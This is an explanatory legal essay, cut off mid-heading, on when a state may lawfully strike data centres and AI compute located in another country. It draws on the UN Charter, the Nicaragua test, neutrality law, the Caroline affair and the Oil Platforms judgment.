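# When a state may use force against data centres and AI compute in another country

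## The rules on force, self-defence and neutral territory

International law forbids states to use force against one another, with an exception for self-defence. For most of its history that exception concerned troops, ships, aircraft and bases. It now also concerns computers, because armed forces do a growing share of their work on servers that private companies own and run, often abroad. On 1 March 2026 drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes this as the first documented deliberate military attack on commercial data centres of this kind.

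Suppose a state at war learns that the enemy's army picks missile targets with software that runs in a data centre in another country. That country has sent no troops and fired no shots. The data centre belongs to a company from yet another country, and hospitals and banks rent machines in the same building. The legal question is whether the state may destroy the data centre.

A strike on a data centre in another country must satisfy several rules, and breaking any one of them makes it unlawful. The state must have a right to use force, normally because it has suffered an armed attack. Force must be the only effective option, and the response as a whole must not exceed what the defence requires. The particular strike must also comply with the rules of warfare that protect civilians. Finally, the country where the data centre stands has rights of its own, which the enemy's conduct does not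 automatically cancel.

### The ban on force and its exception

The ban on force comes from Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the UN's 1945 founding treaty. Member states undertake to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against any other state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Firing a missile into a building in another country is a clear breach, even if the building is privately owned and whatever the owner's nationality, because an explosion on a country's soil is force against that country.

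Force on another state's territory can be lawful if the state that controls the territory consents, if the UN Security Council authorises it, or if the state using force is defending itself or an ally against an armed attack. Australia's government listed these three situations in a 2020 statement, reproduced in *Self-defence*, a collection of governments' legal positions kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Authorisation needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, so a government in conflict with one of those five, or with a close ally of one, can rarely count on it and usually has to rely on self-defence.

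Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". Collective self-defence means that other states may come to the victim's aid. A state that relies on the right must report to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. States disagree over whether the word "occurs" leaves room for anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an attack that is imminent but has not begun.

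### The higher threshold of an armed attack

Article 2(4) refers to "force" and Article 51 to an "armed attack". The leading decision on the difference is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and it also attacked Nicaraguan ports, a naval base and patrol boats directly. By twelve votes to three, the International Court of Justice held that the direct attacks broke customary law, the body of rules that bind states through general practice rather than through a treaty. The judges treated the arming and training of the rebels as a use of force too, even though the United States had employed no armed force of its own in doing it, as Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*,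 point out. (*Jus ad bellum* is the Latin name for the law of self-defence, the rules on whether a state may resort to force at all.)

The United States had argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels were getting weapons through Nicaragua. The judges rejected this. They used the "scale and effects" of an operation to distinguish armed attacks, which are "the most grave forms of the use of force", from lesser forms. A large raid by armed bands that a state sends across a border can be an armed attack, but a mere frontier incident is not, nor is supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support.

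A state can therefore be the victim of unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force. The US government has never accepted this. In its view, any illegal use of force triggers the right of self-defence, and necessity and proportionality are enough to limit the response, so no state has to endure a series of small attacks without using force in return. Finland argues that the Court's distinction between armed attacks and lesser uses of force serves the Charter's purpose of stopping armed action from escalating. Finland's position has more support. On cyber operations, all 55 members of the African Union have endorsed the distinction, and Schmitt and Pakkam found no other government that publicly shares the US view, which they call an outlier.

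Under the Nicaragua judgment, sending weapons to rebels is not an armed attack. Tolerating a commercial lease of computing power to a foreign army probably is not one either, since it is closer to logistical support than to an invasion. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression does cover a state that places its territory at another state's disposal for an attack on a third, but that fits an airbase better than a rack of servers whose tenant the host government may not know. Much of the difficulty with foreign servers therefore arises because the victim has a right of self-defence against the enemy that attacked it, but the building it wants to hit is in a country that did not attack it.

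### Cyber operations and the scale-and-effects test

Bombing a server hall is clearly a use of force, but the legal status of a cyber operation can be unclear. If an enemy uses the servers to launch a hostile cyber operation, the victim needs to know whether it has suffered an armed attack. It also needs to know whether it would be using force itself if it disabled the servers remotely.

Schmitt and Pakkam found that every state that has considered when a cyber operation amounts to force judges it by its consequences rather than the technique used. The most common test borrows the phrase "scale and effects" from the Nicaragua judgment. An operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one, and an armed attack if they are comparable to those of the gravest uses of force. The African Union interprets scale as including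 factors such as how long an operation lasts and what and where its targets are, and effects as the extent of the damage. The Court had devised the phrase for armed attacks only. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding restatement of the law on cyber operations, extended it to the lower threshold of a use of force in 2013, and a growing number of governments have adopted that approach.

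At the physical end there is little dispute. New Zealand's example of an armed attack is an operation that disables the cooling of a nuclear reactor, with serious damage and loss of life. Positions part where nothing breaks and nobody dies:

- France (2019) accepts that an operation causing considerable economic damage could be an armed attack, but excludes operations whose effects are limited or reversible.
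- Germany (2021) looks to destruction of property, injury, death and serious territorial incursions. It describes the assessment as a political decision within a legal framework, which the victim must explain to the Security Council.
- The United States compares the physical damage with that of a bomb or missile. Because it recognises no gap between the thresholds, whatever passes as force also opens the right of self-defence.

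The Netherlands has cautioned that no international consensus exists on operations with very grave but non-material consequences.

This uncertainty is large for data centres. Malware that shuts off the cooling and burns out the machines does damage comparable to a small bomb. An operation that locks the operators out for a day is reversible, and on the French view would fall short of an armed attack. Permanently erasing a country's payment records while leaving every machine intact is harder to classify. Hines, in *Reinterpreting the Legality of Forcible Self-Defence in Response to Non-Kinetic Cyber Attacks*, would allow armed self-defence in that case. Hines's test is whether a hostile act has fundamentally compromised, or is about to compromise, infrastructure that a state needs in order to function as a state, and the victim must have clear and convincing evidence of this. This is a proposal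 for how lawyers should read the Charter, and state practice so far gives it little support. According to France's statement, as of 2019 no state had classed a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack.

Proving who was responsible is a separate obstacle, because attackers route operations through third countries and work through criminal intermediaries. A server's address shows where traffic came from but not who sent it. A 2026 commentary in The National, an Emirati newspaper, argues that it is extremely hard to trace an operation to a state in the short time that self-defence remains credible.

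In 2025 diplomats failed to agree on including the scale-and-effects test in a UN text. A working group open to all UN members had discussed the security of information technology since 2021, and it decided by consensus, so a determined minority could block any sentence. In the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states reaffirmed Article 2(4) and added that digital conduct below the level of force may still violate another state's sovereignty or the ban on intervening in its affairs. The chapter on international law does not mention self-defence. An early draft had said that a digital operation may be a use of force when its "scale and effects are comparable to non-ICT operations" that amount to one (ICT stands for information and communications technologies). According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity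 mechanism*, the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Australia and others supported the sentence, but the chair removed it after Russia, Cuba, Iran and others objected.

The report does not mention Article 51 either. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, record that Austria and South Africa, among others, affirmed a right of self-defence against cyber operations that amount to armed attacks. Cuba, Russia and Syria urged extreme caution because, they said, states had not agreed that a misuse of computers could ever be an armed attack, and saying so would invite escalation. The omission should not be read as a rejection of the right. An expert group that included all five permanent members of the Security Council had already agreed in 2021 that the whole Charter applies to cyberspace, and Schmitt and Pakkam regard the denial of self-defence in this field as baseless.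 But the test for when the right arises still rests on separate national statements, which leave each government considerable discretion.

### Necessity and the two kinds of proportionality

A state that has suffered an armed attack must still meet two conditions before using force in self-defence. Neither appears in the text of Article 51, but the International Court has applied both repeatedly and no state denies them. The first is necessity, which allows force only when nothing short of it would stop the attack. In the case of the server hall, a legal adviser would ask whether the host government would close the enemy's account if asked, whether the company would end the contract, and whether there is time to try either. The classic wording comes from a diplomatic exchange over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces burned in 1837.

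The second condition is proportionality in self-defence, which limits the defensive response as a whole to what it takes to stop and repel the attack. The response may therefore do more damage than the victim has suffered if the attack is still going on, but it must do less if less would be enough. It does not have to use the same means as the attack, so a state may answer a sufficiently grave cyber operation with missiles, or a missile attack with a cyber operation. Poland has explained that if victims could respond only through computers, the right of self-defence would be useless against an attacker that hardly depends on computers.

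The law of armed conflict has its own proportionality rule, called proportionality in attack, which applies to each strike separately. It forbids a strike if planners expect civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule presupposes that the target is a military objective, meaning something whose use contributes to military action and whose destruction brings a definite advantage.

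A strike can pass proportionality in self-defence and fail proportionality in attack, or the reverse. Suppose a state under daily missile fire destroys the one server hall that guides the missiles, which stops the firing for a few days until the enemy has moved its software elsewhere. One raid is a modest response to a continuing bombardment, so it passes proportionality in self-defence. But the hall also dispatched the ambulances and ran the water pumps of a large city, and the planners expected several hundred civilians to die. That is excessive for a few days without missile fire, so the raid fails proportionality in attack. In the reverse case, an enemy battery shells a border post, and the state replies by destroying every military server hall in the enemy's country, all of them in empty desert. Each raid passes proportionality in attack, but the campaign as a whole fails proportionality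 in self-defence because it goes far beyond what was needed to silence the battery.

A strike has to satisfy both the law of self-defence and the law of armed conflict, as the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The law of self-defence governs a government's decision to use force. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or *jus in bello*, governs how the fighting is conducted. It binds aggressor and defender equally, so a state that is lawfully defending itself can still commit a war crime. Lawyers judge the two separately because almost every government at war says it is defending itself. If a just cause relaxed the rules on targets, both sides would claim the relaxation, and civilians would lose their protection because of a decision their governments made. Separate judgement also means that an aggressor's strike can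 comply with the law of armed conflict even though its war is unlawful.

The UN working group also debated this separation. China, Cuba and a few others argued that applying the law of armed conflict to computer networks would turn them into a battlefield. Their opponents replied, correctly, that the rules limit the harm of a war without approving of it. The law of armed conflict gives no state the right to start a war. In the final report, the UN General Assembly repeats an earlier statement that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict".

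### Neutral territory and measures short of force

The law of neutrality gives further protection to a country that has stayed out of a war. The basic text for war on land is still the fifth Hague Convention of 1907. Article 1 makes the territory of a neutral state inviolable, so the states at war (the belligerents) may not carry the fighting into it. In return, Article 5 requires the neutral state to prevent certain activities on its soil, including the passage of troops and supply convoys, the recruitment of fighters, and the building of radio stations for communication with a belligerent's forces. Any restriction the neutral state imposes on trade or communications must apply equally to both sides.

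A neutral state need not stop arms exports to a belligerent or cut it off from telegraph and telephone cables, whether the state or a private company owns them. The 1907 text predates data centres and supports either of two analogies for a rented server. The server could resemble a cable open to any paying customer, in which case the host state breaks no duty by leaving a belligerent's army connected. It could also resemble a military radio station, in which case the host state must act.

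Under older doctrine, when a neutral state failed in its duties, the injured belligerent could step in and end the violation itself. But a breach of neutrality is not in itself an armed attack, so on a strict reading Article 2(4) of the UN Charter still protects the neutral state's territory. Some governments claim that a state may use force where the host is unwilling or unable to stop attacks launched from its territory. Others reject this claim. In a 2021 statement, Brazil rejected it for cyber operations by non-state groups and said the victim state must seek remedies by peaceful means.

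Short of force, the victim state can protest to the host state and ask it to investigate. It can propose negotiation, mediation or arbitration, which are among the methods that Article 33 of the Charter requires states to try first in disputes likely to endanger international peace. It can also bring the dispute before the Security Council. Under a voluntary UN norm for conduct online, a state should respond to appropriate requests to mitigate malicious activity that comes from its territory and is aimed at another state's critical infrastructure. The victim may also resort to retorsion, which covers unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats or ending aid. These steps also matter under the law of self-defence, because a state that has not tried a promising one will struggle to show that force was necessary.

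A countermeasure is an act that would ordinarily break an obligation, such as suspending an aviation agreement, but that the injured state may commit because the other state broke an obligation first. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The purpose must be to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance, not to punish it. The measure must be commensurate with the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not involve force. Before acting, the injured state must normally call on the other state to stop.

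Countermeasures are lawful only against a state that has broken a legal duty. If the host state has broken none, the victim cannot justify hacking into the server hall as a countermeasure against the enemy, even if the operation would damage nothing. Whether a harmless intrusion needs a justification at all is also unsettled. Many states regard sovereignty as a binding rule that such an intrusion can break, but Gronke and Steinbrecher report that the working group reached no consensus on it. The only excuse that requires no earlier wrong by the host is the plea of necessity. A state that relies on it must show that its otherwise unlawful act was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. This plea is distinct from the requirement of necessity in self-defence.

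### How cloud computing is laid out

These rules all depend on location, but computing is only loosely tied to it. A data centre is a building or group of buildings containing servers and the electricity, cooling and network links they need. Cloud computing means renting those servers over the internet. Large providers group their data centres into availability zones, and the zones into regions. An availability zone is one data centre, or several close together, with its own power and connections, so the other zones keep working if one has a fire or power cut. A region is a cluster of zones in one part of a country, close enough together to keep copies of the same data synchronised.

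Customers generally choose a region, and the provider chooses the building. Careful customers keep working copies in two or more zones. Many don't use a second region, which may be in another country, because it costs more. Losing one zone may therefore barely affect an army that planned for it but shut down a clinic that kept everything in that zone.

AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple multiplications at the same time, which is most of what an AI model requires. The processing power they supply is called compute. Training builds a model by using thousands of chips, joined by very fast links, to adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. The result is a file that can be copied and stored elsewhere. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. It takes far fewer chips per copy, and a provider can spread the copies over many sites. Destroying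 a training site therefore delays the next model but leaves existing ones in service wherever copies survive. Destroying an inference site interrupts a service until another site takes over, which may take minutes if there are spare chips elsewhere and months if there are not. This affects necessity, because a strike that interrupts an attack for ten minutes is hard to defend as the only way of stopping it.

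The user's location, the operator's nationality and the machine's location often differ. Providers build where they can get land, electricity and good cables. Customers pick a region for its speed, price or data-protection law. A handful of companies, most of them American, run much of the world's commercial cloud. A military officer in one country may therefore use a program that a company from a second country runs on servers in a third, with a backup in a fourth, and the work can move between sites without the officer noticing.

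Each of these facts has a different legal use. The user's identity shows whether the work serves an armed force. The operator's nationality indicates which government can order the company to drop a customer. The machine's location determines whose territory a strike would violate. In 2025, the states in the UN working group reaffirmed that each of them has jurisdiction over infrastructure in its territory. UNIDIR warns that the computing one army relies on may be spread across several neutral states, and that an opponent intent on cutting it off could feel compelled to strike far from the fighting.

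## The burning of the Caroline, 1837

The classic test for using force in a country at peace comes from a night raid on the Niagara River, which separates Canada from the state of New York. In December 1837 militia in Upper Canada, then a British colony, put down a short rebellion. The rebels who escaped to New York gathered American volunteers, and on 16 December they occupied Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the river. By 29 December they had several hundred men and twelve cannon there and were firing at people on the Canadian shore. The American steamboat *Caroline* brought them men and arms. Lord Ashburton, whom Britain later sent to settle the dispute, gave these details in a letter reprinted in *The Diplomatic and Official Papers of Daniel Webster* (1848).

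The militia's commander, Allan MacNab, asked a naval officer, Andrew Drew, whether he could "cut that vessel out", meaning seize it from its mooring, as Forcese recounts in *The Raid*. Drew's party expected to find the boat at Navy Island but found it moored at Schlosser, on the New York shore, and went ahead. They boarded it in the dark, set it on fire and towed it into the current. Many later accounts exaggerate what followed. Watt (1931), in *The case of Alexander McLeod*, found proof of only one death, that of an American, Amos Durfee, and established that the boat sank a mile or two above Niagara Falls instead of going over them.

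The United States was at peace with Britain and asked for an explanation within a week. It complained mainly about the violation of its territory. President John Tyler later told Congress that if the boat's owner had joined the rebels, the government would not press a claim for the loss of the boat, but that this had no bearing on the invasion of American soil. Likewise, a cloud company that knowingly serves an army at war may have a weak claim for the loss of machines in its data centre, but the country where they stand would still have its own claim for the violation of its territory.

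Britain took more than three years to answer the formal American demand for redress. In November 1840, New York arrested a Canadian deputy sheriff, Alexander McLeod, for murder and arson in the raid. Britain demanded his release, arguing that the raid had been a public act, for which the government was responsible rather than the individuals who carried out its orders. Daniel Webster, the new American secretary of state, accepted that principle but could not stop a prosecution in a state court. A jury acquitted McLeod in twenty minutes, and Watt's evidence shows that McLeod had been miles away on the night of the raid. The case had forced Britain to take official responsibility for the raid, so Webster could now ask Britain to justify it legally.

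### Webster's conditions and Ashburton's reply

Webster set out his conditions on 24 April 1841 in a letter to Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington. He accepted that nations have a right of self-defence, but wrote that only a "clear and absolute necessity" could justify hostile acts inside a country at peace. Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

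That much concerned the decision to enter. Webster added that even if the raiders had been entitled to enter, they must have done nothing "unreasonable or excessive", because an act that necessity justifies must stay within the limits of that necessity. Britain therefore also had to show that:

- warning the people on board was impracticable or would have been useless;
- the raiders could not have waited for daylight;
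- they could not have tried to separate the innocent from the guilty;
- seizing and holding the boat would not have been enough.

Webster wrote this to challenge Britain over a single raid, and some of it reads more like cross-examination than a legal code. Later lawyers generalised it. His demand that Britain justify entering US territory became the usual statement of necessity in self-defence, and his demand that it justify how the raid was conducted became an early statement of proportionality.

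Webster also defended his own government's record. The frontier was long enough to cut Europe in half, he wrote, and no government could prevent every crime along it. A government owed its neighbour good faith, all proper means of prevention, and punishment of offenders. This standard, which requires effort but not success, is also sensible for a government with thousands of rented servers on its soil. One of Webster's proofs was weak, however. He cited an Act of Congress that gave officials stronger powers to stop armed expeditions into Canada, but Congress passed it in March 1838, ten weeks after the raid.

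Ashburton replied on 28 July 1842 and accepted Webster's principles almost entirely. He called respect for foreign territory "the most essential foundation of civilization", but said a strong enough necessity could suspend it, though only "for the shortest possible period" and "within the narrowest limits imposed by that necessity". He asked Webster how long you must wait for the authorities to act when a man standing on their ground, where you may not follow him, strikes at you with a weapon long enough to reach you.

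Ashburton's strongest point was that the American authorities had shown no sign of stopping the attacks on Canada. British protests had achieved nothing, and an American militia regiment on a neighbouring island had looked on while shots were fired from that island at Canada. He took the account of the regiment from a letter by the American government's own investigator. Ashburton also defended the conduct of the raid. He said Drew had attacked at night to reduce the loss of life, had burned the boat because the current was too strong to bring it away, and had towed it out first so that the fire would not harm people or property at Schlosser.

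Ashburton was less convincing on the phrase "no moment for deliberation". He argued that the raiders had no time to deliberate because they discovered only on the river that the boat was on the American side. But that discovery did not by itself rule out turning back. Forcese's *Impasse* describes an affidavit, produced by Britain itself, in which an American captured in the raid recalled the watchman telling the crew to sleep well because they would be ferrying more men the next day. This supports the British claim that reinforcements were about to arrive. It also suggests that the boat would have left the American shore within hours. Drew might then have caught it in Canadian waters, though in daylight and within range of the rebels' cannon.

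By Britain's account, the rebels had already invaded Canada and were firing on it, so the raid responded to an attack already under way. Yet Webster's words have become the usual starting point for arguments about attacks that have not yet begun, including arguments over strikes on nuclear facilities.

Ashburton admitted "a violation of territory", which his government regarded as very serious, and regretted that Britain had not explained and apologised at once. Webster answered on 6 August that the President accepted this and would not pursue the complaint. The two governments agreed on the test but never on whether the raid had met it. Neither letter mentions payment.

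### Justified, excused or wrongful

Lawyers can classify a brief incursion into a neutral country's territory as justified, excused or wrongful. If it was justified, the intruder had a right to enter and owes no apology. If it was excused, the intruder violated the neutral country's rights, but the circumstances relieve it of responsibility, except perhaps for paying for the damage. If it was wrongful, the intruder owes full reparation, which can include compensation, an acknowledgement of the breach and a formal apology.

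Ashburton's letter partly supports both descriptions. He wrote of necessity having "suspended" a principle, which suggests a justification, because a suspended principle does not seem to bind anyone. But he also wrote that a state may plead necessity, as a defendant pleads an excuse, and he conceded a violation and said that an apology had been due. An excuse fits the exchange best, because both men assumed that the United States kept its right throughout and that Britain owed it something afterwards. However, the letters were a settlement between governments that wanted to avoid a war, and neither man was trying to distinguish justification from excuse.

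The modern rules are in the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which the General Assembly took note of in 2001. Under Article 21, an act is not wrongful if it is lawful self-defence, which protects the defender against a complaint from its attacker. The Commission deliberately left open how self-defence affects the rights of third states, so a defender that damages a neutral country's territory cannot assume that Article 21 excuses the damage.

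Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the plea of necessity. The International Law Commission regarded the *Caroline* as really a case of necessity, from a time when the law on force was very different. Under Article 25, the act must be the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose right is affected or of the international community. A state cannot use the plea if it helped to bring about the emergency, or if the obligation it broke rules the plea out.

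The plea of necessity cannot excuse aggression. Article 26 excludes every excuse for breaking a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may never set it aside, and the ban on aggression is such a norm. Some lawyers have argued that a small armed incursion falls short of aggression and so might still be excusable. But the Charter already specifies when an emergency permits force, and the Commission did not intend Article 25 to add another exception. A government that sends a team across a border with explosives to destroy a server will almost certainly have to rely on self-defence.

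The International Court of Justice ruled on a short, limited intrusion in its *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers in October 1946 and killed more than forty sailors. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence. Britain argued that such a limited operation did not threaten Albania's territory or independence. The judges unanimously rejected this and held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. They treated Albania's failures as an extenuating circumstance, and ordered no payment for the sweep because declaring the violation was sufficient satisfaction. A brief intrusion without hostile intent is therefore still unlawful, though the intruder may owe less for it.

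A state that successfully pleads necessity may still owe compensation, because Article 27 leaves open the question of payment for material loss. *Investment tribunals the duty of compensation in cases of necessity* explains that such a payment is not reparation, since an act covered by necessity is not wrongful. The duty to pay therefore needs some other legal basis. In the investment disputes the paper discusses, all the states that had pleaded necessity denied owing anything. A company whose server a foreign government has disabled cannot rely on being compensated.

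### When a neutral state does not stop the enemy

The *Caroline* letters concern a neighbour that failed to control private adventurers. A related rule applies in wars between states, when one side uses a neutral country's territory and the neutral state does not stop it. The best-known statement of this rule is paragraph 22 of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022), a non-binding restatement that a group of experts completed in 1994. The manual forbids hostile acts in neutral waters and requires the neutral state to prevent them as far as its means allow, and paragraph 22 covers what happens when prevention fails.

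The UK government has adopted the rule in its military manual. The neutral state must end the violation. If it does not, the injured side must notify it and give it a reasonable time to act. The injured side may use force only if the violation continues and is a "serious and immediate threat" to its security, and there is no "feasible and timely alternative". It may use only as much force as is strictly necessary to meet the threat.

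These provisions were written for warships. On land, according to *Neutrality*, an American military training text, a belligerent may be justified in attacking enemy troops in a neutral country that cannot or does not keep them out. Rule 153 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) extends the idea to computers. If a neutral state fails to end one side's exercise of belligerent rights on its territory, the other side may take the steps needed to end it, including cyber operations. The manual attaches similar conditions about the seriousness of the violation, the immediacy of the threat and the lack of alternatives.

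Whether the rule survives the UN Charter is disputed. It dates from a period when states could lawfully go to war and so could enforce their rights by force. Article 2(4) now forbids this. *The armed attack exception to neutrality in international peace and security law* says the ban on force has raised serious questions about the place of traditional neutrality law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court said that neutrality applies in every international armed conflict, but "subject to the relevant provisions" of the Charter, which is compatible with either view.

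Supporters of the rule point out that military manuals written long after 1945 still contain it. They also argue that without such a remedy, an army could attack from a neutral country too weak or frightened to object, and its victim could only protest.

A third position is that the conditions apply as part of self-defence, not as a separate right. A state under attack may defend itself against its enemy, and if the enemy conducts part of the attack from neutral soil, the conditions in paragraph 22 describe when it is necessary to respond there. If the rule is part of self-defence, only the victim may rely on it, whereas under the ordinary law of neutrality an aggressor could also do so, and could lawfully bomb a neutral country for failing to stop the victim from defending itself from there. This makes the third position the easiest to reconcile with the Charter, although the neutral state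 can still object that it attacked nobody. Governments that answer this objection usually rely on the "unwilling or unable" claim.

A similar problem arose in 2026, when the United States attacked neutral ships while enforcing a blockade of Iran. The law of armed conflict has traditionally allowed a blockading navy to use force against ships that try to break through. But Finucane and Ingber (2026), in *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter*, see the attacks as pointing to American violations of the Charter against four countries. If they are right, a state can violate the Charter by using force against a neutral even when the traditional law of armed conflict permits it.

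The neutral state may also deny breaching any duty. In 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, Attorney General Robert Jackson defended American military aid to Britain and its allies by arguing that states no longer had to be impartial between an aggressor and its victim. The argument was controversial then. A government that hosts servers for a country under invasion could repeat it today, and if it is correct, hosting them does not breach neutrality. For Gulf states with American bases on their territory, the question is whether they count as neutral at all.

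### A short intrusion against one server

Suppose again that an army picks its missile targets with software on a rented server in a neutral country. Operators from the country under fire break into the server over the internet, disable only that machine, and log out within twenty minutes. Nobody is hurt. How far the conditions permit this depends first on whether the operation counts as force.

If the machine works again after a restart, most governments would probably not call the operation force, and the government responsible could plead necessity for any breach of sovereignty. If the operation destroys the hardware or uses a small bomb, that government needs the right of self-defence and cannot avoid the dispute over neutral territory. Keeping the operation short helps to show restraint but does not change which rules apply. Both governments called the *Caroline* raid a violation even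 though it was over in a night.

The injured side then has to identify what the neutral state failed to do. If a rented server resembles a public telephone line, the neutral state may leave it connected, and paragraph 22 and Rule 153 do not apply. Both are easier to apply to a machine that the enemy's army installed and controls for its own use.

Notice is the hardest condition for a secret operation to meet. A government that receives a warning can order the company to close the account, perhaps within hours, but the warning may leak, and the enemy can copy its software to another country even faster. Under the wording of the British manual, the injured side must still notify the neutral state and wait for a reasonable time. Webster's test is more flexible, since he would have excused the raiders from giving a warning that was impracticable or useless. A reasonable time could be very short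 during a missile attack, but it could hardly be zero if the neutral government is cooperative and can be reached.

The threat must also be immediate, which depends on what the server is doing. A server running software that selects tonight's targets would meet this test, but one running the same army's payroll or training a model for use next year would not.

The injured side usually has more alternatives than the British had on the Niagara. It might block the connection between the server and the missile units, jam their radios, attack the launchers in enemy territory, or ask the company's home government to intervene. The claim of necessity would also fail if a backup abroad could take over within minutes.

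Webster's questions about conduct apply quite directly to data centres. Separating the innocent from the guilty means leaving the other customers on the machine alone, which may be impossible if a hospital shares it. Seizing the boat instead of burning it corresponds to suspending the software instead of erasing it. Ashburton's "shortest possible period" applies to hidden code, which intruders often leave behind so that they can return. A state that leaves such code has not ended its intrusion, even if the server is running normally again.

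Secrecy also causes a problem after the operation. A government that relies on self-defence must report to the Security Council, and one that wants the neutral state to accept a plea of necessity must explain the emergency. A government that denies its involvement can do neither. Britain's silence about the *Caroline* led to McLeod's arrest and a serious risk of war, and the dispute ended only after Britain had admitted the raid, given its reasons and expressed regret.

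## American attacks on Iranian oil platforms and the 2003 judgment

In *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003), the International Court of Justice ruled on whether the US Navy's destruction of Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf had been necessary. No court ruled on whether the *Caroline* raid was necessary, because Britain and the United States settled that dispute by letter. The platforms resemble a data centre with a military tenant because they were commercial installations that, according to the United States, Iran's forces also used to attack ships.

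### The attacks and the lawsuit

Iran and Iraq went to war in September 1980, and from 1984 ships of many countries came under attack in the Gulf. Kuwait asked the United States and other countries to register some Kuwaiti tankers under their flags. The United States registered eleven, and the US Navy began escorting them in July 1987. WorldCourts reproduces the full judgment, which describes what followed.

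On 16 October 1987 a missile hit one of these tankers, the *Sea Isle City*, near Kuwait's harbour and injured six of the crew. The United States blamed Iran. Three days later four American destroyers approached the Reshadat oil complex, warned the crew by radio, and wrecked the R-7 platform with gunfire and explosives. They then went on to a second platform, R-4. According to press reports of a Pentagon briefing, R-4 had not been in the original plan, and the navy saw it as a "target of opportunity".

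On 14 April 1988 an American warship, the USS *Samuel B. Roberts*, struck a mine in international waters near Bahrain while returning from escort duty. The explosion injured ten sailors and killed nobody. Four days later American forces attacked the Salman and Nasr oil complexes as part of a larger operation, Praying Mantis, which also destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other naval vessels and aircraft. Iran said both complexes were out of action for about four years. After each attack the United States reported to the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence.

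Iran sued in 1992. The Court had jurisdiction only under a 1955 treaty of amity, which guaranteed freedom of commerce between the two countries but allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests". The judges interpreted that exception in light of the law of self-defence, and found by fourteen votes to two that it did not justify the attacks.

Iran still won nothing, because the attacks had not interrupted any trade between the two countries. Iraqi raids had already put the Reshadat platforms out of production, and by April 1988 an American embargo had stopped imports of Iranian oil. In *The World Court Finds that U.S. Attacks on Iranian Oil Platforms*, Bekker (2003) sums up the result as an unlawful use of force that did not break the treaty. The court never stated outright that the United States had violated the UN Charter, though that follows from its reasoning.

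### Proof of an armed attack

The United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it and that the attack was grave enough to count as an armed attack. The judges did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile, because if the evidence left that open, the United States had failed to prove its case.

There was little evidence that Iran had fired the missile. Nobody had recovered fragments of it, and the judges found the satellite pictures of alleged Iranian launch sites too unclear. A Kuwaiti officer had seen a missile pass overhead, but he gave his statement only ten years later, and the Arabic version left out the missile's bearing. Shipping publications had blamed Iran, but the judges did not know what those reports were based on, and warned that many reports can come from a single source.

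The United States had better evidence about the mine. Searchers found other mines nearby with Iranian serial numbers that matched those on mines aboard the *Iran Ajr*, an Iranian vessel that American forces had boarded the year before. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time.

The United States also relied on a series of earlier incidents. Even if Iran had been behind all of them, the judges did not think that these incidents and the tanker attack together amounted to an armed attack. A missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* in particular, and nothing showed that Iran had meant its mines for American ships. The judges left open whether mining a single warship could be an armed attack.

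The court's reasoning about aim is questionable. A state that scatters mines in a busy shipping lane knows that they will hit somebody. If a victim must show that it was the intended target, the most indiscriminate attacks become the hardest to respond to lawfully. The same problem would arise with malicious code that spreads by itself and happens to disable another country's hospitals.

The judgment also leaves unclear how strong the evidence has to be. *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003) objects that the Court never stated its standard of proof in a case that depended so heavily on evidence. It calls the mine evidence "rather weighty" by any test, and notes that the Court dealt with it in one paragraph after spending fifteen on the missile. *Separate Opinion of Judge Buergenthal* (2003) points out that the Court asked for "sufficient" evidence about the missile, then faulted the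 mine evidence for not being "conclusive".

Later cases have not settled the standard of proof. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) identifies three standards in the Court's decisions. Under the least demanding, a party's evidence is conclusive if the other side does not rebut it. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* finds that an implicit standard for self-defence emerged from the Nicaragua and oil platforms cases, but that the position has been unclear again since the Court's 2005 judgment on Uganda's operations in Congo. A legal adviser told that an enemy was probably behind a cyber operation therefore cannot say whether "probably" would satisfy the Court. Code that matches an earlier operation suggests who made it, as a matching serial number does for a mine, but somebody else may have copied or planted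 it.

### Necessity and proportionality

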